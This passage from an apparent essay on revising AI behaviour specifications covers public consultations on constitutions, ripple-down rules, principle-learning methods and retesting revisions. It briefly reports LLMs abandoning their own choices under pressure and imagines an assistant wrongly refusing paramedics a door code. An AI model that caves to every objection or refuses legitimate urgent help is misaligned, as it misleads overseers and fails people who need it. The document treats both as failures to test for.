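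Anthropic then trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. Unlike OpenAI's study, this one measured the behaviour of a model trained on the public's text. It doesn't show that participants would have preferred that model's answers, or that the wording they supported caused the lower bias.

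The researchers still made choices that affected the result. They removed some statements, merged others, decided how much agreement a statement needed, and rewrote the remaining ones in a form suitable for training. Participants voted on the statements rather than comparing how wise they were, as participants did for Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph. Anthropic did not replace the constitution it used for its commercial models with the public one, but it later adopted a principle about disability rights from the project for Claude 3.

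People can also criticise a published specification without being invited to. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Outside critics allege that it omits, among other things, the law of armed conflict, which governs whom and what armed forces may attack. The constitution prohibits help with weapons capable of mass casualties and with illegitimate seizures of power, but an assistant could respect both prohibitions and still help a lawful army choose a target that the law of armed conflict forbids it to attack.

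Whether this is an omission depends partly on which models the document covers. Anthropic limits it to its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. If those include models for military use, the rules on targeting may belong in another text. The critics' complaint would then be instead that the public can't read the rules where they matter most.

A ranking study would probably not produce this objection unless its organisers had already thought to include a military case, while a reader who knows the subject can notice the gap herself. But people who read and comment on a long constitution unprompted are mostly specialists and enthusiasts, so their objections are more useful for finding omissions than for learning what the public wants.

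### Who has the last word

OpenAI's staff chose the prompts for the consultation, its models interpreted the Spec, and its reviewers decided which proposals to accept. Yet its account of the consultation opens by saying that "no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave" for everyone. LLMBase also points out that the provider, rather than the public, had the final say on the proposals.

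The outcomes fit this description. In the political clarification, participants wanted something that OpenAI's principles already allowed. Many of them wanted a different principle on tailored political content, but the company kept its own. OpenAI acted on some of what people said, so this isn't evidence that it ignored the public. But agreement can't show who has authority, and when the two sides disagreed about tailored content, the company prevailed.

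The Spec's structure limits public influence further. Each rule has a level of authority, and neither users nor developers can override rules at the top two levels, Root and System. OpenAI warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules. In the October version, the rule on tailored political content is at Root and the rule on erotica is at System, so some of the strongest disagreements were about rules that the public had the least chance of changing. Below those levels, people can often just ask the model for what they want, such as a different tone or length, without needing a consultation.

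There are good arguments against handing the decision to the participants. Nobody elected them, they spent a short time on a few prompts each, and a bad rule could harm people who weren't consulted. A majority might also vote away a protection that a minority depends on. OpenAI remains responsible for what its models do, and it may know about forms of misuse that it can't safely describe to a survey panel.

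These arguments support limiting the public's authority more than they support denying it any. They also leave OpenAI to decide what its models may produce, even though it has a commercial interest in the outcome and one of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". Its reviewers may have rejected tailored political persuasion purely because of the risk to the public, but participants have no way to check that or to appeal the decision.

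Openness gives outsiders some influence over a specification, but not control. OpenAI published its reasons for declining changes and released the participants' answers as a public dataset, so other researchers can run a different interpreter on the same answers and check whether they find the same gaps. OpenAI says that many changes since the first Spec have come from public feedback, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributed that February's major update partly to outside comments. People are more likely to comment if they can see that earlier comments led to changes.

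For a public consultation to have authority, the developer would have to commit to acting on the results before knowing them. It could list the rules that are open to change, let participants vote on the final wording, and agree to adopt any amendment that passed a stated threshold. An independent body could check whether the developer had kept to this agreement. The developer could keep some safety rules off the list, as long as it said which ones and why.

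The home-care agency could do this on a small scale by letting a panel of clients block any change to rule 3 that the law doesn't require. Even if the panel approved every such change for five years, its members would have had authority, because the agency would have needed their consent each time.

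## Turning critiques into revised text

A panel of clients may have the power to block a change to rule 3, but someone still has to write the change. An objection usually concerns only one of the many cases a rule covers, so whoever revises the rule has to guess which other cases the objection applies to. People who maintained medical software in the 1980s had the same problem, and pathology laboratories were still using one of their solutions two decades later.

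### Attaching exceptions to cases

An expert system is a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the Ripple Down Rules method to Garvan ES1, an expert system that added comments to patients' biochemistry results to help their family doctors. Garvan ES1 was frustrating to maintain. In rule-based systems of that kind, a new rule was easy to add but "invariably affected the prior performance of the system", according to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*.

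Paul Compton and R. Jansen thought the trouble began when engineers asked experts to explain how they reach a conclusion. In their view, experts can't do this and can only justify the conclusion in a particular context, by pointing to features of the case. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* likewise describes experts as good at judging cases and bad at stating knowledge in the abstract. With ripple-down rules, the expert therefore gives a justification only when the system gets a case wrong, and the correction applies only in that context.

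Richards explains the method with an example about animals. Suppose a system has two rules: an animal that croaks is a frog, and any other animal with black spots is a leopard. The system stores each rule with the case that prompted it, known as its cornerstone case. The frog rule's cornerstone case is a frog that croaks and reproduces in water. The next case is a toad that croaks, reproduces in water, and has black spots and short back legs.

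1. The system applies the frog rule because the toad croaks. It never reaches the leopard rule.
2. The expert rejects "frog" and enters "toad".
3. The expert compares the toad with the stored frog and picks a feature that only the toad has. Reproducing in water won't do, but short back legs will.
4. The system attaches an exception to the frog rule, so that a croaking animal with short back legs is a toad. The frog rule itself stays as it was.
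5. The system reruns the stored cases and confirms that the frog and the leopard still get the right answers.

The check protects only stored cases. In step 3 the expert could have picked black spots, since the stored frog has none. The system would still classify every stored case correctly, but it would call the next spotted frog a toad, and the expert would have to add an exception to the exception. Richards reports that corrections usually go only two or three rules deep.

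The home-care agency could handle Joan's objection in the same way. Suppose the stored case for rule 3 describes a father who has eaten nothing for three days, and the assistant rightly tells his son. Joan's case differs because she has excluded her son, so the agency adds an exception for relatives whom a client has excluded. The assistant would still tell the father's son. An exception for relatives who have stolen from the client would also separate the two cases, but it wouldn't cover a client who has excluded her daughter for some other reason.

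A wrong conclusion can also come from more than one rule. In a later version of the method, which allows several conclusions per case, one rule might identify frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies. Both would misidentify a toad that croaks and eats flies, so each needs a patch. Commercial versions can add the second patch automatically after the expert writes the first. Similarly, the agency's exception for a client who has collapsed had to switch off the rules about brevity and staff time as well as the one about privacy.

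### Results from pathology

PEIRS, the first system of this kind in clinical use, grew to 2,000 rules, according to *Paul Compton's home page*. Its commercial successor, LabWizard, had processed about 30 million patient reports by the time of Richards's review. Experts took about a minute to add a rule, even when the system already had thousands. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) describe one laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted six million cases, about one rule for every 375 cases.

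These figures show that specialists can keep correcting a large set of rules without slowing down, but they don't measure how accurate the rules were. The clearest evidence of value that Compton and colleagues offer is that the pathologists kept adding and refining rules.

The method also suits pathology better than it suits values. A test result is either above a threshold or not, so a rule about it works the same way every time. "Likely serious harm" has to be interpreted, and the most important fact in a case, such as Joan's wish to exclude her son, may not be in the record until she mentions it.

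### Building principles from reasons

An LLM can work from looser material than a list of features, such as a sentence about why someone preferred one answer. Bell and colleagues call their way of doing this Grounded Constitutional AI. An LLM rewrites each reason as one or more general principles, software groups the similar ones, and the LLM summarises the five most central principles in each group. Each summary then gets a score for how well it predicts people's choices:

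score = correct predictions / (relevant choices + 9)

The 9 in the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to nine choices and right about all of them scores 0.5, while one that is relevant to 900 and right about 70% of them scores 0.69. This works well for matters of tone, but it could eliminate a rule about clients who have collapsed. The method compensates by taking half of the final list from people's general statements about how AI should behave. It ranks groups of these statements by how similar the statements in each group are, as a rough sign of consensus.

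Bell and colleagues compared a list of ten such principles with ten that Inverse Constitutional AI had drafted from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the grounded list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the difference almost disappeared, and the principles drafted from choices alone scored slightly higher for fairness. People seem to have preferred the grounded list for its overall coverage. An agency that asks critics only about single amendments could therefore miss a serious gap in the full set, even if each rule is good.

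The comparison can't show how much the reasons helped, because the grounded list also included the general statements. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the grounded list, and those themes are much more common in the general statements than in the reasons. A fairer test of the reasons would add the same general statements to both lists.

Participants were also judging principles drawn from other people's reasons, so they couldn't say whether a principle expressed what the original person meant. When the LLM broadens a reason that is too narrow, as it is meant to, it could remove a condition that the person cared about. Bell and colleagues describe the lists as candidates that the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

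### Learning rules from labelled errors

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, automate the whole cycle of finding errors and changing rules. Their task is to mark private information in legal, financial and medical documents, using examples in which the private phrases are already labelled. The system starts with no rules and repeats these steps:

1. An LLM applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents.
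2. A program lists the private phrases it missed and the harmless ones it marked.
3. Another LLM reads these errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
4. If the decision is to add or edit, a separate LLM writes the new wording.
5. The system tries the revised rules on the same eight documents and keeps them if the score improves.

From time to time it also scores the rules on 16 other documents, and returns the version that did best on those. One rule it learned for legal documents is to mark specific dates of personal events such as births, but not vague references such as "on a day in June".

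The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), as a percentage. P is the share of marked phrases that are private, and R is the share of private phrases that the system marks. The table gives the results for the largest model tested, alongside two methods that rewrite a prompt without keeping it as a list of rules (GEPA and MIPRO) and the best of several ready-made tools.

| Documents | MAC | GEPA | MIPRO | Best ready-made tool |
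|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 44.3 | 57.3 |
| Financial | 45.5 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 26.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

Across three model sizes, MAC beat both rewriting methods in eight of nine comparisons. It lost on medical documents with the smallest model, scoring 9.7 to GEPA's 16.5. Thareja and colleagues suspect this model couldn't diagnose errors involving 49 kinds of medical information.

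The scores are rough because each field has only 16 test documents. Elsewhere in the paper, the largest model's score on medical documents is about 16 instead of 26.7, which would put MAC behind both rivals. That lower score rose to almost 50 when the system showed the model five similar labelled documents along with the rules. The gain on financial documents was much smaller. Still, for specialised material, providing labelled examples with the rules may help more than refining the wording further.

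MAC treats its labels as correct, and its labels don't include reasons. If the agency's critics had labeled replies as good or bad, the system could learn rules that reproduce those labels, including ones the critics would now take back.

### One text, several verdicts

Even a good revision has to be interpreted before it yields a verdict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the interpreter matters. They used six LLMs to draft principles from three sets of human choices between chatbot answers. For each pair of answers, an LLM recorded which answer each principle favoured, or that the principle didn't apply. They then compared two ways of reaching a verdict from the same principles. Either an LLM judge read the list and chose an answer, or the answer favoured by more principles won.

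They also refined the principles by testing them on sample choices, discarding the weak ones, and having an LLM rewrite the middling ones using examples where each had succeeded or failed.

| | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and majority vote reach the same verdict | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two different LLMs agree on which answer a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| LLM judge matches the human choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
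| Majority vote matches the human choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |

A list of principles can lead to different verdicts because it doesn't say what to do when they conflict. When the son asks about his father's meals, safety favours telling him, while privacy and the father's independence favour declining. An interpreter that follows the majority of the principles would decline, one that always puts safety first would tell him, and an LLM judge could do either.

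Refinement reduced such conflicts, often by adding an exception. One refined principle is to prefer concrete detail "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". But an exception also adds text to interpret, which may be why agreement between LLMs hardly changed. Some additions were also redundant. One principle is to prefer accurate instructions unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case accuracy should be prioritised.

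Part of the disagreement between LLMs is noise, since a single LLM that applied the same unrefined principles twice agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. The agency should therefore run each interpreter several times before deciding what to repair. It can then compare their readings of each rule and their overall verdicts.

| What the agency finds | What the critique probably calls for |
|---|---|
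| Interpreters disagree about what a single rule favours | Clearer text |
| They agree about each rule but not about the verdict | A priority rule, or a stated trade-off |
| One interpreter differs from the others and from careful readers | A better interpreter |
| They all agree, and the critic still objects | A change in what the rule requires, or a record of her dissent |

Priority rules are easy to check, but they don't always match how people decide. Clifford and colleagues also tried letting the most accurate relevant principle settle each case. With refined principles, this matched 62.5% of human choices, slightly fewer than the majority vote. A strict order works better for firm rules, such as giving rescuers a door code, than for choices in which several modest considerations add up.

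The wording that critics like best may not be the easiest for a model to follow. *C3AI* found that principles describing good behaviour matched people's preferences better than principles describing bad behaviour, but models trained on a list of principles followed the negative ones better. So even wording that critics approve needs to be tested on the model that will use it.

### Marking what people have not agreed

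Sometimes a revision should record a disagreement instead of resolving it. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking the provision as contested in such cases. They would mark a provision as settled when discussion ends without material objection, and as underdetermined when the writers deliberately leave a question to whoever interprets or deploys the system, for example because the law differs between countries.

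Anyone may ask for contested status but must show that the provision qualifies, so that the label doesn't become a way of avoiding hard decisions. The committee that writes the main text also writes the minority version, since a different group might draft it less well. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly and can later adopt the minority wording as the main text. In the meantime, an assistant might describe both positions, follow the main one by default, or refer the matter to a person. Describing both positions wouldn't help a neighbour outside a locked door, so the agency would need a default for emergencies.

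Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether people acting in bad faith could ruin this process. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of 50 decides. Developers, who always act in good faith, hold 25 of the seats, and randomly chosen citizens hold the rest, so even if half the citizens act in bad faith, about 75% of the committee acts in good faith. They counted the process as robust if no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful in at least 95% of runs. It stayed robust with up to 55% of citizens acting in bad faith when they proposed harmful provisions, and up to 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

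The result depends heavily on how the committee votes. Good-faith members wrongly support a harmful provision 15% of the time, and bad-faith members support it 95% of the time. With half the citizens acting in bad faith, a harmful provision can expect

37.5 × 0.15 + 12.5 × 0.95 = 17.5 votes

which is well below the 25 it needs. If citizens held all 50 seats, it could expect 25 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.95 = 27.5 votes and would usually pass. The process tolerates so many bad-faith citizens because developers have half the seats and the simulation assumes they are honest. A company with a commercial interest in the text may not deserve that assumption, and reserving seats for it leaves citizens with less power.

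The simulation also assumes that bad-faith citizens don't coordinate, and it has no separate groups with different values. Each provision is either harmful or harmless, a hidden fact that good-faith members usually detect. That assumption may fit attempts to slip in a plainly dangerous provision, but it doesn't fit rule 3, because Martha and her neighbours disagree in good faith about what counts as harm.

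Even when every citizen was honest, the committee finished with an average of 465 items still waiting, because it could handle only 20 in each round. An agency that invites critiques therefore needs enough people to read them.

### How repairs go wrong

A revision can fit the case that prompted it and little else. Szymanski and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting in people's criteria. Clifford and colleagues' system, for example, drafted a principle in favor of answers that avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures". Before refinement, a majority vote of the principles they selected matched 69.5% of the choices used to select those principles, but only 60.7% of new choices. OpenAI's automated loop ran a similar risk by keeping the amendments that scored best.

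Other repairs cause regressions, breaking verdicts that used to be right. MAC risks this because it accepts a change that helps with eight documents without rechecking earlier batches. Its occasional test on 16 other documents can reveal a lower overall score but not which old verdicts changed. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that a new rule may conflict with existing ones or spoil correct predictions. Ripple-down rules limit the damage by confining each exception to one branch. But in ordinary prose, a new sentence about privacy may change how an LLM reads the rule about safety, so the agency has to rerun all its stored cases.

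Long lists of principles can work less well than shorter ones. On one of Clifford and colleagues' three sets of choices, majority voting got worse after 20 to 30 principles because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. *C3AI* cut a list of 58 principles to 15 and kept strong results on safety tests.

Exceptions are also mathematically limited in what they can express. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of d principles, where d is odd. For 31 principles that is 32,768 endpoints, while a strict order of priority needs only 63. If a critic thinks that many small considerations together outweigh a large one, nobody could write that as a readable list of exceptions. The agency would do better to weight the considerations, or to state the balance in words and add examples.

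A draft can also get worse when the reviser accepts every objection. An LLM may be prone to this, given how often Wu's models abandoned their own choices under pressure. The agency can test for it by giving the LLM opposite objections in separate runs. In one, Martha says carers should never tell relatives anything, and in the other, a daughter says they should tell her everything. If the LLM adopts both without question, it isn't weighing either. The agency should also include some objections based on false claims and some that are clearly right, since an LLM that rejected everything would be no better.

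### Retesting a revision

These failures are hard to see in the case that prompted a repair, so the agency needs other cases and the people who objected in the first place. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Set cases aside.** Before anyone revises the text, collect cases that the reviser won't see. Include both ordinary messages and cases written to test the rule's limits, and have critics record their verdicts.
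2. **Write near neighbours.** For each repair, write a case that looks different but should get the same treatment, and one that looks similar but shouldn't. For the door code, these might be a client who is lying motionless on the kitchen floor and the man who "collapsed on the sofa" after bingo.
3. **Run both versions.** Apply the old and new texts to all these cases and to every stored case. Use the same interpreter several times, then repeat with another one.
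4. **Go back to the critics.** Show them the replies that changed, without saying which version produced which. Mix in a few cases they have already judged.
5. **Check the wording.** Ask each critic whether the new text says what she meant, and ask other people it affects whether they can accept it.
6. **Decide, then replace the cases.** Adopt, narrow or withdraw the repair. Add the used cases to the store and write new ones before testing another version.

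The old text also needs repeated runs, because some of its verdicts will change from one run to the next. Without them, the agency might mistake random variation for an effect of the revision.

Suppose the agency has set aside 200 cases and the two versions consistently give different replies in 20 of them. Critics prefer the new reply in 15 and the old one in 5. If the versions were equally good and the cases independent, the new one would win 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time, so the revision is probably an improvement on average. Someone still has to read the five cases it lost, because the text isn't ready if the assistant refuses to give paramedics a door code in one of them.

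Critics may also contradict their earlier answers. If Joan now rejects a reply that she approved last month, the agency should show her both verdicts and ask what changed. She may have noticed a flaw in the new rule. Or she may have changed her mind about her son, in which case the agency should update her list of excluded relatives and leave the rule alone.
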